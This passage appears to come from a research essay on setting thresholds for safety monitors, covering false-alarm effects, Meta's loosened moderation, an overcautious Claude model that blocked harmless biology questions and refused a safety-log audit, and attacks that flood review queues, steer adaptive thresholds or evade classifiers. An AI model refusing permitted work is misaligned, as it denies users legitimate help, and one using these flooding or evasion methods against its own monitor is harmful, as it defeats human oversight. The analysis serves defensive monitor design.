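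*Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) asked people, within a month of a tornado event, what they had done. People in counties with higher false alarm ratios responded differently to warnings, as the cry-wolf effect would predict. But a county's actual ratio did not predict how common its residents thought false alarms were. This is puzzling if distrust is the cause, because people would presumably have to notice false alarms before they came to distrust warnings. The paper also reports that most earlier research on hurricanes, tornadoes and floods had found no cry-wolf effect.

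*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), a larger study, also found no sign that false alarms made people less likely to act. It used four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. The actual false alarm ratio in a person's county did not predict whether they had taken protective action, and people who thought false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to act. However, the average ratio in these counties was about 87%, so the surveys are weak evidence of what happens when a reliable warning system becomes unreliable.

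Experiments with drivers have also had mixed results. In *False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles*, drivers who had received a false warning were slower to make way for a real emergency vehicle, but those who had received two were no slower than those who had received one. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored the warnings whether or not the system was fairly reliable.

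People who review alerts may be more prone to the effect than people in the path of a tornado. A resident who ignores a warning may die, but a reviewer who dismisses a real alert may never learn that it was real. Reviewers also check each alert and learn that most are false, while nobody officially tells residents that a tornado warning was a false alarm. These differences make Axelsson's prediction plausible, but the tornado studies can't confirm it.

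The US National Weather Service has nonetheless acted on its concern about false alarms. Lim and colleagues report that since 2012 its false alarm ratio has fallen, but so have the share of tornadoes it warns about and how much notice it gives. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, Simmons said that reducing false alarms had merit. But his 2009 paper found that false alarms and short notice had about the same effect on casualties, and concluded that the service could not save lives by accepting more missed tornadoes in return for fewer false alarms, or the reverse.

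### Meta raises its thresholds

In January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company's filters would need much higher confidence before removing a post. The filters would focus on illegal content and severe violations, and Meta would act on less severe violations only after someone reported them. Reducing false positives was not the only motive, since he also said the change would let people share their beliefs. He acknowledged that Meta would "catch less bad stuff".

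According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company was removing millions of items a day in December 2024 and estimated that 10% to 20% of these removals might have been mistakes, not counting its action against large spam attacks. It then raised the thresholds of its automated systems, sometimes required several reviews before a removal, and turned off systems that made too many mistakes. By the end of March 2025, it had halved its mistakes in the United States.

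The fall in mistakes doesn't show that Meta's judgements became more accurate, because Meta also acted on less content in a range of policy areas. A monitor can halve its mistakes by removing half as much. A better measure is the precision of Meta's removals, which its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put at over 90% on Facebook and over 87% on Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives about 91% and 92% for the first half of 2026. The estimate for December 2024 implies 80% to 90%, so precision has probably improved, though Meta may have calculated the figures differently.

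It is harder to tell how much people's exposure to harmful content increased. Meta publishes the prevalence of each kind of violation, which is the estimated share of content views that break the rules. For bullying on Facebook, prevalence rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% in the first quarter, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. The prevalence of violent and graphic content rose more.

| Period | Violent and graphic content on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change |
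|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| First quarter of 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing, and the effort to reduce mistakes |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new reviewer training, which affected the measurement |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automated detection |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The figure roughly tripled, but higher thresholds don't account for all of that rise. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) contains the clearest admission that violent content increased on Facebook because of changes made to reduce mistakes. Meta then tried to limit the increase, partly by improving its enforcement guidance. Loosening this monitor let more harm through, but Meta's figures don't separate that effect from the others.

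The mistakes behind the policy were ordinary errors. Meta did not suggest that anyone had caused them on purpose.

### Complaints about Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and researchers soon complained about a hidden safeguard. WinBuzzer (2026) reports that the safeguard altered answers in cases of suspected distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers. Fortune describes it more broadly, as covering the development of frontier language models. Researchers objected that worse answers could distort their evaluations without their knowledge, and the critics included AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic.

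Anthropic gave way almost immediately. A spokesperson apologized and told Fortune, "We made the wrong tradeoff." The company said it would make the safeguard visible and openly send suspected requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

WinBuzzer points out that a visible safeguard may be easier to probe. An evader can now see which requests trigger it, and Bursztein advises operators to withhold that kind of feedback. Anthropic was still probably right to make the safeguard visible, because a researcher who doesn't know that a monitor has interfered may publish false results.

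These complaints were about what a hidden safeguard might do to research, and they don't establish how many legitimate safety experiments it affected. Fable 5 refused to audit agent logs for Hall and Thompson, which is a clearer first-hand example of blocked safety work, though the cause of the refusal is unknown.

There is better evidence that Fable 5's other filters blocked harmless questions. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" triggered a switch to a weaker model, although the question later got a normal answer. Anthropic has since confirmed that it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users.

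Nobody was attacking the classifiers in these cases. The people who set them off were using the model normally.

Anthropic later tightened its cybersecurity classifier in response to the Amazon jailbreak but loosened its biology classifier. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a less capable model, and the company wants to give researchers access through a separate program for trusted users.

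Meta accepted that it would miss more minor violations, while Anthropic tried to cut false positives without letting dangerous requests through. They probably chose differently because they expected different harms; Anthropic thought misuse of Fable 5 in biology could be catastrophic. If so, an attacker trying to get a monitor loosened is more likely to succeed when the operator considers the harm tolerable.

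### False malware samples and the Kaspersky allegation

The antivirus industry has had both a confirmed false-alarm attack and an unproven allegation about who was behind such attacks.

Jia and Batchelder (2013), who worked at Microsoft, describe the confirmed attack. On March 7, 2013, Microsoft's antivirus software wrongly identified clean files as malware, affecting hundreds of thousands of customers. The day before, someone had sent Microsoft's automated systems hundreds of clean files containing fragments of the patterns that antivirus products look for. The systems used these files to create new detection rules, which made this a poisoning attack. Microsoft corrected the errors within eight hours and then found evidence of other attacks on itself and other companies.

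In August 2015, Reuters published allegations by two anonymous former employees of the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky Lab. They said the company had tricked rivals' products into flagging harmless files for more than ten years, mostly between 2009 and 2013 (iTnews' version, *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*). They said its engineers added malicious code to common files and submitted them anonymously to VirusTotal, a Google service that shares suspicious files with security companies, so that rivals would also flag the clean originals. The alleged motives were to win market share and to punish companies that copied Kaspersky's detections.

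Kaspersky Lab (2015) called the accusations "meritless and simply false". It acknowledged running a one-time experiment in 2010. It uploaded 20 harmless files to VirusTotal to show that companies were copying one another's verdicts, and said it had published the results. Reuters reports that Kaspersky told VirusTotal that ten harmless files were malicious, and that as many as 14 companies flagged them within a week and a half. Kaspersky also said it was itself the victim of such an attack in 2012.

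The experiment shows that Kaspersky knew rivals could be misled, but it was done openly and isn't evidence of a secret campaign. Dr.Web, a Russian competitor, had run a similar test. Its chief executive, Boris Sharov, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that the company had sent slightly modified clean files to a testing laboratory and said they were clean. Seven antivirus products flagged them anyway, and a week later half of all products did. Sharov doubted that Kaspersky had deliberately attacked anyone and questioned the timing of the story.

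The former employees declined to describe any specific attack in detail, and Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the attack on Microsoft. An Avast executive had suspected malware writers of having fun at the industry's expense. Somebody clearly carried out these attacks, but their identity and motive remain unknown.

The companies' response is better documented. They became less willing to accept a competitor's verdict and spent more on preventing false positives. AVG received waves of doctored files about four times a year for roughly four years, until it set up filters and improved its detection. Batchelder wanted to fix the weakness that had made the attack possible, so he told his staff not to look for the culprit.

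### From ordinary errors to deliberate ones

An attacker benefits from discrediting a monitor only if the attacker causes false alarms, people blame them on the monitor, the operator loosens it, and harmful content then gets through.

The attack on Microsoft shows that outsiders can cause false alarms in a live product. Meta's experience shows that an operator may loosen a monitor because of false positives and that more harm may follow. But none of the cases above shows an attacker completing the whole sequence, from causing false alarms to doing harm once the monitor is loosened.

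The argument's weakest assumption is that operators would treat deliberate false alarms like ordinary ones. Neither the RedHerring experiment nor the SpamBayes work tested whether people would stop using a discredited monitor. The antivirus companies that discovered they were under attack kept their products running and checked their data more carefully.

However, that evidence is biased toward failed attacks. If an operator never discovers the attacker, it will think its monitor is bad and may do what Meta did. A successful attempt to discredit a monitor would then look like an ordinary policy change. There's no evidence that this happened at Meta or Anthropic, and the false positives at both companies have simpler explanations.

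Scale is another obstacle. Suppose a platform removes a million posts a day and 10% of the removals are mistakes. To raise that share to 20%, an attacker would have to cause 125,000 more wrongful removals every day. They would probably also have to sustain this, because a short burst can look like a technical fault. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes a bug that briefly more than doubled the company's false positives in late 2025, and does not mention the company loosening its filters in response.

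A small monitor would be much easier to discredit. If it removes 100 posts a day with the same error rate, 12 or 13 more wrongful removals would be enough. An attacker might also need only a few embarrassing mistakes, since people remember a blocked question about protein more easily than an error rate. No one has tested whether a few such examples alone could change an operator's policy, and Anthropic took about two months to loosen its biology filter even though it knew from the start that the filter was too broad.

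## Setting the threshold against both attacks

An operator who sets a threshold trades missed harm against false alarms. The textbook method assigns a loss to each kind of mistake and picks the threshold with the lowest expected loss. This works well if the traffic doesn't depend on the threshold, but attackers change their content when the threshold moves. The method also leaves out the limit on how many alerts people can read.

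### The cost rule

Suppose a monitor estimates that an item has a probability *p* of being harmful. Let *M* be the cost of missing a harmful item and *F* the cost of a false alarm. The operator should flag the item when letting it through has the higher expected cost:

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the monitor should flag anything with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful.

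The probability *p* depends on the base rate, *b*. Let the likelihood ratio, *LR*, be how many times more common this kind of content is among harmful items than among harmless ones. Bayes' theorem then turns the rule into:

*LR* > (*F* / *M*) × (1 − *b*) / *b*

On the chatbot service from the earlier examples, where 0.01% of conversations are harmful, the operator should flag content that is at least ten times as common in harmful conversations as in harmless ones. The required ratio would be 1 if 0.1% of conversations were harmful, and 100 if 0.001% were. An operator who copies a threshold from a test in which half the items were harmful will therefore flag far too much real traffic.

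The best threshold depends heavily on the penalties assigned to missed attacks and false alarms, which are partly a matter of opinion. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) tested a guard that decides which of a coding agent's actions need a person's approval. The penalty was 50 points for letting a catastrophic action run and 1 point for interrupting someone over a safe action. On 125 deliberately difficult actions, the policy with the lowest total penalty was to send almost everything to a person. Turan acknowledges that a less extreme ratio would change this result.

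If false alarms carry no penalty, the rule flags everything. In *Reflections and Fragments*, La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this for chatbots trained against simulated attackers. If the training objective counts only harm, refusing every request is an optimal strategy, although it makes the chatbot useless. They therefore look for the most helpful strategy among those that never allow harm.

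### When attackers react to the threshold

The cost rule assumes that the likelihood ratio for given content is fixed, but evaders can change it. *Adversarial classification* (2018) gives the example of fraudsters who learn that huge transactions attract attention and switch to smaller, more frequent ones. Small transactions are then more likely to be fraudulent than they were in the bank's past data.

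*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models this as a game between a spam filter and a spammer. The filter moves first and applies the cost rule to ordinary mail. The spammer then finds the lowest-cost change that gets each blocked message through, and makes it only if the cost is less than the value of delivery. In one version, adding a word cost 1 point and delivering a spam message earned 20, so the spammer could add up to 20 words.

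The filter then adjusts again, this time to the spammer's strategy. For each incoming message, it adds up the probabilities of all the spam messages that the spammer would have disguised as that message. An innocent-looking message becomes suspicious if it is the easiest disguise for a lot of spam.

Dalvi and colleagues tested both filters on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. The table shows how many spam messages each filter missed when they counted blocking a legitimate message as 10 or 1,000 times as bad as missing a spam message.

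| Spammer's method | Ordinary filter, cost 10 | Ordinary filter, cost 1,000 | Attacker-aware filter, cost 10 | Attacker-aware filter, cost 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No changes | 94 | 165 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Adding words | 481 | 481 | 93 | 164 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 408 | 414 | 164 | 229 |

Neither filter blocked more than two legitimate messages in any of these tests. Without an attack, the ordinary filter missed more spam when false alarms were weighted more heavily, as the cost rule predicts. Once the spammer added words, the ordinary filter missed all the spam at both settings, while the attacker-aware filter did about as well as without an attack.

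The attacker-aware filter had an unrealistic advantage because it was given the exact penalty the spammer incurred for each change and the spammer's method of choosing changes. The spammer also knew the ordinary filter perfectly, an assumption that Lowd and Meek criticized a year later.

The new filter also classifies a message that looks like obvious spam as legitimate if it could easily have been disguised, because a rational spammer would have disguised it. Dalvi and colleagues point out that this reduces false alarms. But applied literally, the rule would also let through spam from a lazy spammer who changed nothing.

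When Dalvi and colleagues repeated the word-adding game for many rounds, the strategies never stabilized. The spammer added innocent words, the filter learned to associate them with spam, and the spammer switched to others. Once the first words looked innocent again, the spammer went back to them. Dritsoula et al. (2017) later studied equilibria in such games, including the role of randomization.

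The game covers only evasion and leaves out false-alarm attacks, because Dalvi and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot alter innocent messages.

### Adding review capacity

To account for alert floods, the calculation has to include review capacity, *C*. Suppose *n₁* harmful and *n₀* harmless items arrive in a day, and *a*(*t*) bait alerts score above the threshold *t*. The total number of alerts is:

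*A*(*t*) = *n₁* × *TPR*(*t*) + *n₀* × *FPR*(*t*) + *a*(*t*)

If reviewers open alerts in random order and judge them correctly, the expected number of harmful items they catch is:

catch(*t*) = *n₁* × *TPR*(*t*) × min(1, *C* / *A*(*t*))

The last term is the share of alerts that somebody reads. It equals 1 until alerts exceed review capacity, then falls.

In the chatbot example, the monitor flags 90 of the 100 harmful conversations and about 1,000 harmless ones, and reviewers can handle 1,200 alerts. If an attacker adds 5,000 bait alerts, the total rises to about 6,090. Reviewers can then read only about a fifth of them, so the number of harmful conversations they can expect to catch falls from 90 to about 18.

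Suppose the operator responds by raising the threshold, which lowers the true positive rate to 60% and the false positive rate to 0.01%. Ordinary traffic now produces only about 160 alerts. The number of alerts the bait still triggers depends on how high it scores.

| Bait alerts at the original threshold | Caught at the original threshold | Caught at the higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 60 |
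| 5,000, all scoring below the higher threshold | 18 | 60 |
| 5,000, all scoring above the higher threshold | 18 | 14 |
| 50,000, all scoring above the higher threshold | 2 | 1 |

Raising the threshold works very well against bait that barely triggers the monitor. If the bait is blatant, the higher threshold discards real alerts and leaves the flood in place. At 50,000 blatant bait alerts, neither threshold helps, and the operator has to deal with the flood another way.

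The higher threshold can be worthwhile even if it removes only some of the bait. In the example with 5,000 bait alerts, reviewers catch more harmful conversations at the higher threshold if it removes more than about 1,100 of them. It can even help against a small flood of blatant bait, because it also removes most of the ordinary false alarms. With 1,000 blatant bait alerts, reviewers would catch about 52 harmful conversations at the original threshold and 60 at the higher one. With more than about 1,700, they would catch more at the original threshold.

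While reviewers can read every alert, the catch depends only on the true positive rate, so an operator with time to spare should lower the threshold. Once the queue overflows, the expected catch equals review capacity multiplied by precision, so the operator should look for the threshold at which the largest share of alerts is real.

A higher threshold also makes evasion easier. If it moves from 0.80 to 0.90, a request that scores 0.95 needs a much smaller change to get through. Undisguised requests also get through more often. In the example, the chance that a harmful request scores below the threshold rises from 10% to 40%, so three independent attempts have a 78% chance of at least one success instead of 27%. An attacker could therefore send easily made, low-scoring bait to get the threshold raised, then exploit the higher threshold.

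It is therefore sensible to leave some review capacity unused on ordinary days. Suppose a threshold in between has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 0.03%. It produces about 380 alerts a day and catches 80 harmful conversations instead of 90. But if 800 blatant bait alerts arrive, reviewers can read everything and catch all 80, whereas at the original threshold they would catch about 57. Whether this protection is worth missing ten more harmful conversations every day depends on how likely a flood is, and there is little public evidence about that.

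Real queues rarely select alerts at random. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026) replayed recorded computer activity through an intrusion detector whose queue accepted a limited number of alerts. With a limit of ten, earlier alerts filled the queue and it discarded both alerts about a real attack, even though four of the detector's five component models had flagged them. A higher limit kept both. Because the two alerts concerned the same episode, this result shows that such losses can happen but not how often they do. In another recording, the queue kept the alerts for both attacks with a limit of ten and lost them with a limit of five.

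### Backlogs and tired reviewers

The formula treats each day separately, but unread alerts can carry over to the next. *Two Can Play That Game* (Shah, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) simulates a security operations center where about 1,919 alerts arrive each hour and analysts can inspect 1,920. The center can also call in extra analysts for up to 28,800 more inspections over two weeks. An automated policy controls when they come in, and an attacker who can see the backlog and how many extra inspections remain chooses when to send extra alerts.

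The center considered waits of up to four hours acceptable. When the attacker could send 28,800 extra alerts, as many as the reserve could inspect, the defense kept the average wait to three hours or less, even if the attacker could send them all at once. With 10% more alerts (31,680) and a daily limit, the attacker pushed the wait above four hours in 22% of the simulated hours. That many alerts would add only about 5% to the center's normal traffic.

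The attacker could also succeed by making the center waste its reserve. The center had to call in analysts for at least 15 minutes, enough for 60 inspections, but the attacker could send alerts in batches of 30, so the center called in more help than it needed. Once the reserve had run out, the attacker used the remaining alerts to build up a backlog, and the wait was unacceptable in 12% of hours.

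Shah and colleagues retrained the policy on this attack. The new version tolerated a somewhat larger backlog before calling for help, and the wait stayed under two hours 95% of the time. Operators who move a threshold in response to alert volume could learn from this, because if they react to every small rise, an attacker can control them with little effort. The simulation measured waiting times, not missed intrusions, so it doesn't show how much harm the backlog would cause.

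The capacity formula also assumes that reviewers are as careful with their last alert as with their first. Turan modeled a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first 25 reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each additional review, down to a minimum of 20%. In the model, an attacker hides one malicious action among harmless ones that may also need approval.

At a low threshold, the guard sent 88% of harmless actions to the reviewer, and after 50 harmless actions the malicious one had a 40% chance of approval. At a higher threshold, the guard sent 26%, and the attack always failed with fewer than about 100 harmless actions. This added protection, which Turan calls "headroom", was gone by about 250.

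The 0% success rate assumes that the guard still sends the malicious action to the reviewer at the higher threshold. If the action scored below that threshold, the agent would carry it out without review. In a separate simulation that counted such misses, the best policy sent 64% of all actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when every action was sent. The number of reviews at which people tire is an assumption, so these results show why more review can be worse but not what threshold is best for real people.

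*RADAMS* (2021) adds that an operator must give an alert a certain amount of effective attention before deciding about it. A reviewer who keeps switching between alerts may therefore open many but settle few, which would make the number opened a poor measure of *C*.

### How an attacker would choose

An attacker who wants to get something harmful past a monitor can disguise it or flood the reviewers. The table compares the two.

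| | Evasion | Alert flood |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per attempt | Finding a disguise takes effort, and the disguise may spoil the content | Bait can be cheap because it needn't be useful, but the attacker needs a lot of it |
| Visibility | Failed attempts may raise alerts; a successful one doesn't | The extra alerts are visible, though reviewers may take them for ordinary errors |
| Access | It helps to know whether each attempt got through | The attacker must know what triggers the monitor and may need many accounts |
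| Success | The harmful item scores below the threshold | Nobody reads the alert about the harmful item in time |

In the chatbot example, an undisguised harmful conversation has a 10% chance of escaping the monitor. About 1,070 bait alerts would raise its chance of escaping both the monitor and the reviewers to 50%, and 5,000 would raise it to 82%. To match these floods, an evader would need a disguise that works 50% or 82% of the time. If the service limits each account to ten conversations a day, the smaller flood takes 107 accounts, while a good disguise needs only one and can be reused.

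The monitor's response matters at least as much. If the monitor blocks harmful requests automatically, flooding the review queue won't get a request answered, so the attacker has to evade detection. If it only sends alerts to a queue, the attacker gets the answer immediately and can delay the consequences by flooding the queue. When the alerts are silent, the attacker also can't tell whether a disguise worked, which makes flooding relatively more attractive.

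Evasion sometimes depends on luck. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (2019) describes a detector for port scans, in which an intruder probes a computer for ways in. The detector counts certain packets over a few seconds and raises an alert when the count exceeds a fixed number. An intruder can send fewer packets than that, but ordinary traffic adds to the same count and may push it over the limit.

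The attacks can also overlap. An evader who makes 1,000 failed attempts may produce 1,000 alerts, which fill the queue as bait would. Unlike bait, these alerts contain evidence of real misuse, and a reviewer who opens one may suspend the account. An AI system trying to evade its own monitor could in principle also choose between hiding its behavior and overloading its human reviewers.

### Thresholds that adjust themselves

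An operator can have software adjust the threshold so that the monitor raises a steady number of alerts. This protects reviewers from overload, but anyone who can trigger alerts can also influence the threshold.

Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, analyzes a common rule of this kind. After each item, the software updates the threshold:

new threshold = old threshold + *η* × (*e* − *α*)

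Here *e* is 1 if the item raised an alarm and 0 if it didn't, *α* is the target alarm rate, and *η* controls how fast the threshold moves. With a target of 10%, each alarm raises the threshold nine times as far as each item without an alarm lowers it. The monitor therefore raises alarms on 10% of items in the long run, as long as the threshold stays within a fixed range.

That guarantee does not ensure that the monitor catches anything. Atarmla proved that a lasting jump in scores produces only a limited number of extra alarms, equal to the size of the jump divided by *η*. In simulations with *η* at 0.05, a jump of 2 points caused 40 extra alarms. The alarm rate then returned to 10%, although the scores were still 2 points too high.

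A slow rise is even harder to notice. When scores rose by 0.001 points per item, the alarm rate settled at 12%, no matter how far the scores had risen. In one run, a sudden jump of 4 points briefly pushed the alarm rate to 26%, but a gradual rise of 8 points never pushed it above 14%. A smaller *η* makes slow changes easier to see, but the threshold takes longer to recover after a legitimate change, and no setting avoids both problems.

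Atarmla studied faults rather than attackers, but the same arithmetic shows how bait could raise the threshold. Suppose the chatbot service uses this rule with a target of 0.1%, or about 1,000 alerts a day. Each alarm then raises the threshold 999 times as far as a quiet conversation lowers it. At a million conversations a day, the effect of one bait alert takes about a minute and a half to wear off, and the effect of 45 in quick succession takes about an hour. If blatant bait makes up 0.1% of all traffic, it produces the target number of alerts by itself, and the threshold rises until almost nothing else triggers one. Reviewers still receive their usual 1,000 alerts a day, so they can't detect the attack from their workload.

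An attacker could also do the reverse and mount a false-alarm attack without sending any bait. If the attacker doubles the traffic with bland conversations that never trigger an alert, the rule lowers the threshold until it flags everybody else's conversations twice as often.

*ConformalShift* (Vashagh and Vashagh, 2026) showed that an attacker can steer an adaptive threshold. The target was a simulated heart monitor that detects ventricular beats, a kind of abnormal heartbeat. A classifier first picks the most likely type of beat. A second layer uses conformal prediction, a method that lists every type it can't rule out and adjusts its thresholds according to past errors. This layer recovered about 70% of the ventricular beats the classifier had missed.

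The second layer learns from doctors' delayed diagnoses. It becomes more inclusive after missing a ventricular beat and stricter after catching one. The attacker changes only the order in which genuine heartbeat records arrive, so that the layer learns from its catches sooner and from its misses later. By the time the targeted beat arrives, the layer is too strict to list it as possibly ventricular.

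This worked on four of six targets with one classifier and six of ten with another. Random reordering worked 4.4% and 12% of the time. On a second collection of heart recordings, the attack worked on five of 15 targets with each classifier. The samples are small, and the attacker has to know the monitor well enough to replay its updates. Every record and diagnosis was authentic, so checking each one for tampering would not have helped. The attack worked even though the monitor limited how far its thresholds could move and pulled them back toward a starting value.

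*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested another approach on AI safety classifiers. A detector compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed sample of earlier ones. If the two sets differ too much, the system adjusts its decision rule to the new traffic by giving more weight to old examples that resemble it.

The adjustment failed for three of the four classifiers without producing an error message. The software separated old examples from new ones so easily that it gave all the old ones the same minimum weight, which left the rule almost unchanged. Simplifying the data before comparing it fixed this for two classifiers on one type of change, but Leong didn't test the fix on the others.

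The detector's false alarm rate also rose from 4.3% to 23.4% when harmless traffic came from a mixture of sources, such as creative writing and computer code. Recalibrating it on similar traffic brought the rate down to 2.6%. Leong didn't simulate a deliberate attack, but an attacker could presumably trigger a recalibration by sending unusual, harmless text.

Evasion had the opposite effect. Leong took 22 harmful prompts that an automated search had altered to evade one classifier and fed them to the system repeatedly. The detector monitoring that classifier's scores missed the change in 38 of 40 runs, because most of the altered prompts scored like ordinary harmless ones. An adaptive threshold that relies on the same scores can't correct for this kind of attack.

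An attacker can therefore push adaptive thresholds in both directions. They are still useful for following ordinary changes in traffic, but the operator should limit how far the software can move them without a person's approval. Updating them from a random sample of traffic that people have labeled would also help, because bait would then count only in proportion to its share of traffic, and reviewers could label it harmless. SpamBayes' adaptive thresholds show another drawback, since they protected legitimate mail from a poisoned filter only by marking nearly all spam "unsure".

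### Separate thresholds for blocking, queueing and logging

A single threshold forces the operator to treat every alert the same way. With three thresholds, the monitor can record mildly suspicious items, send more suspicious ones to reviewers and block only the most suspicious.

The cost rule also applies when items can be sent for review. Suppose missing a harmful item costs 1,000 points, wrongly blocking a harmless one costs 20, and a review costs 1 and always gives the right answer. Review then has the lowest expected cost when the chance of harm is between 0.1% and 95%, and automatic blocking has the lowest above 95%.

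During an alert flood, reviewing one alert means leaving another unread, so each review carries a larger penalty. If that penalty rises to 10 points, review is worthwhile only for items with a 1% to 50% chance of being harmful. The operator should then let more borderline items through and block more items without review. A flood can therefore both help evaders and get innocent users blocked, even if the operator responds sensibly.

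Automatic blocking does protect the review queue from blatant bait. Suppose that 40 of the 90 harmful conversations flagged in the chatbot example score high enough to block, along with 20 of the 1,000 harmless ones. The monitor also blocks all 5,000 blatant bait conversations, leaving reviewers with 1,030 alerts. They can read all of these, so they catch the 50 harmful conversations that weren't blocked, but the service wrongly blocks 20 harmless ones. If blocked users appeal, however, those appeals also need review, and an attacker could file one for each of the 5,000 bait conversations.

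An attacker who knows about the blocking threshold would aim the bait just below it. Reviewers would then face 6,030 alerts and catch about 10 of the 50 harmful conversations in the queue. With the 40 already blocked, about 50 harmful conversations would be stopped, compared with 18 if the monitor sent everything to review.

Evaders can also learn where the threshold is from what gets blocked, whereas queueing and logging can be silent. This is a reason to set the blocking threshold high and the other two lower. If an evader gets past the block, the attempt may still be queued or logged.

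*Combating Informational Denial-of-Service (IDoS) Attacks* (2021) suggests making some alerts less noticeable, for example by removing their sound or showing them in a light color, so that they don't interrupt a reviewer. Another reviewer can take these alerts, or they can wait if they aren't urgent. Reviewers can then give each important alert more attention, but an attacker who can make a harmful item look minor can get its review delayed.

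Logging can use a much lower threshold because logged inputs take up storage, not reviewers' time. In one of Leong's tests, a second classifier disagreed strongly with the first on 37 of 49 prompts that the first had missed. Leong had set the alarm so that about 5% of ordinary inputs would trigger it, which is 50,000 a day on the chatbot service. Reviewers couldn't read that many, but the service could easily store them and search them after discovering an attack.

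Logs are also useful when no single message is suspicious. La Malfa and colleagues study attackers who split a harmful request into pieces that each look innocent. The same piece may be harmless in one conversation and complete a harmful request in another, but a monitor that scores each message separately must give it the same score in both. Checking a fixed number of recent messages isn't enough in general, because the crucial piece may have come earlier. A monitor needs some running record of the conversation, and a log that keeps only high-scoring messages would omit the innocent-looking pieces.

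The operator also needs a rule for items that have no score. Leong found that three AI models used as monitors returned no valid score in 100 attempts each when limited to 16 tokens of output, because their hidden reasoning used up the limit. The software recorded a default score instead. An operator who lowers the token limit to get through a flood could therefore disable the monitor without noticing. Sending unscored items to the queue avoids this, but then anyone who can make the monitor run out of tokens can fill the queue.

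## Limiting floods without helping evaders

Raising the threshold doesn't stop blatant bait, so 5,000 such alerts still cut the number of harmful conversations the chatbot service's reviewers catch from 90 a day to at most about 18. The operator has to keep bait out of the queue or help reviewers skip it. Every method delays, hides or discards some alerts, and an evader will try to get a real alert treated the same way.

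### Limits per account

The simplest measure is to cap how many alerts from one account can enter the review queue each day. If the 5,000 bait alerts come from 50 accounts and the cap is 4, only 200 enter the queue. Reviewers then have about 1,290 alerts, read 1,200 of them and catch about 84 of the day's 100 harmful conversations. But if the bait alerts come from 5,000 accounts, one from each, the cap blocks none of them.

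How well the cap protects the queue therefore depends on the price of an account. With a cap of 4 alerts per account, an attacker needs 1,250 accounts to get all 5,000 alerts into the queue. If each account costs a dollar and the service suspends it within a day, the flood costs $1,250 a day. Requiring a phone number or a payment card raises the price, but it also turns away some legitimate users and does little against an attacker who hijacks existing accounts.

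An evader can exploit the cap with one account. Four bait alerts in the morning use up the day's allowance, and if the system discards any further alerts, no reviewer sees the harmful request that follows in the afternoon. It is safer to hold the extra alerts and let a higher-scoring one replace a lower-scoring one in the queue. The cap should also apply only to the queue, so the monitor still scores everything the account sends and blocks what it would normally block.

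Operators can also review alerts from established accounts first, much as platforms favor reports from users with a good record. Suppose new accounts produce all the bait and half of the ordinary alerts, both real and false. Reviewers who start with the 545 alerts from established accounts have time for 655 of the other 5,545. They catch about 50 harmful conversations instead of 18. However, a flagged conversation from a new account then has a 12% chance of review instead of 20%, so an evader would benefit from opening a new account and waiting for a flood.

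### Grouping and discounting similar alerts

Software can group similar alerts so that reviewers can dismiss repetitive bait together. But a reviewer who opens 5 alerts in a group of 5,001 has only a 0.1% chance of finding the real one, so an evader would imitate whatever bait is filling the queue. Grouping only exact copies prevents this, but then the attacker can easily avoid the grouping by varying the bait.

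Software can also give less weight to signals that occur often. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested this in a simulated company network modeled on Google's published infrastructure. The system combines weak signals about a person or device into one risk score, and each signal has the weight:

*w* = *s* / (1 + *f* / 10)

Here *s* is the signal's own score and *f* is how many times a day its rule fires. This discount cut false positives to 30 a day, from 290 with a weaker discount, and the system still detected the same share of attacks.

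The discount is dangerous when a common signal is also the important one. In one experiment, Canale had the simulated company install 300 harmless new programs a day, so the signal for a previously unseen program kept only about 3% of its weight. Detection of attacks that used new malicious programs fell from 70% to 5%. Anyone able to trigger a rule a few hundred times a day could presumably cause the same drop on purpose, though the experiment didn't include such an attack. Counting how often the rule fires for each account separately would help, because one account's noise would then not reduce the weight of the same signal from another.

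### The order of review

Reviewers who can't read everything usually start with the highest scores. This works well against weak bait but very poorly against blatant bait, because blatant bait goes to the front of the queue. The table shows the expected catch with 5,000 bait alerts, assuming real alerts are spread evenly through the ordinary ones.

| Order of review | Bait scores below all other alerts | Bait scores above all other alerts |
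|---|---|---|
| Highest score first | 90 | 0 |
| Random | 18 | 18 |
| Half the reviews by score, half at random | 54 | 10 |

Reviewing alerts in random order guarantees a minimum chance that a real attack gets reviewed. An attacker can lower that minimum by adding more bait, but not by changing the kind of bait. Using random order for only some of the reviews seems a reasonable compromise for an operator who doesn't know what kind of bait to expect.

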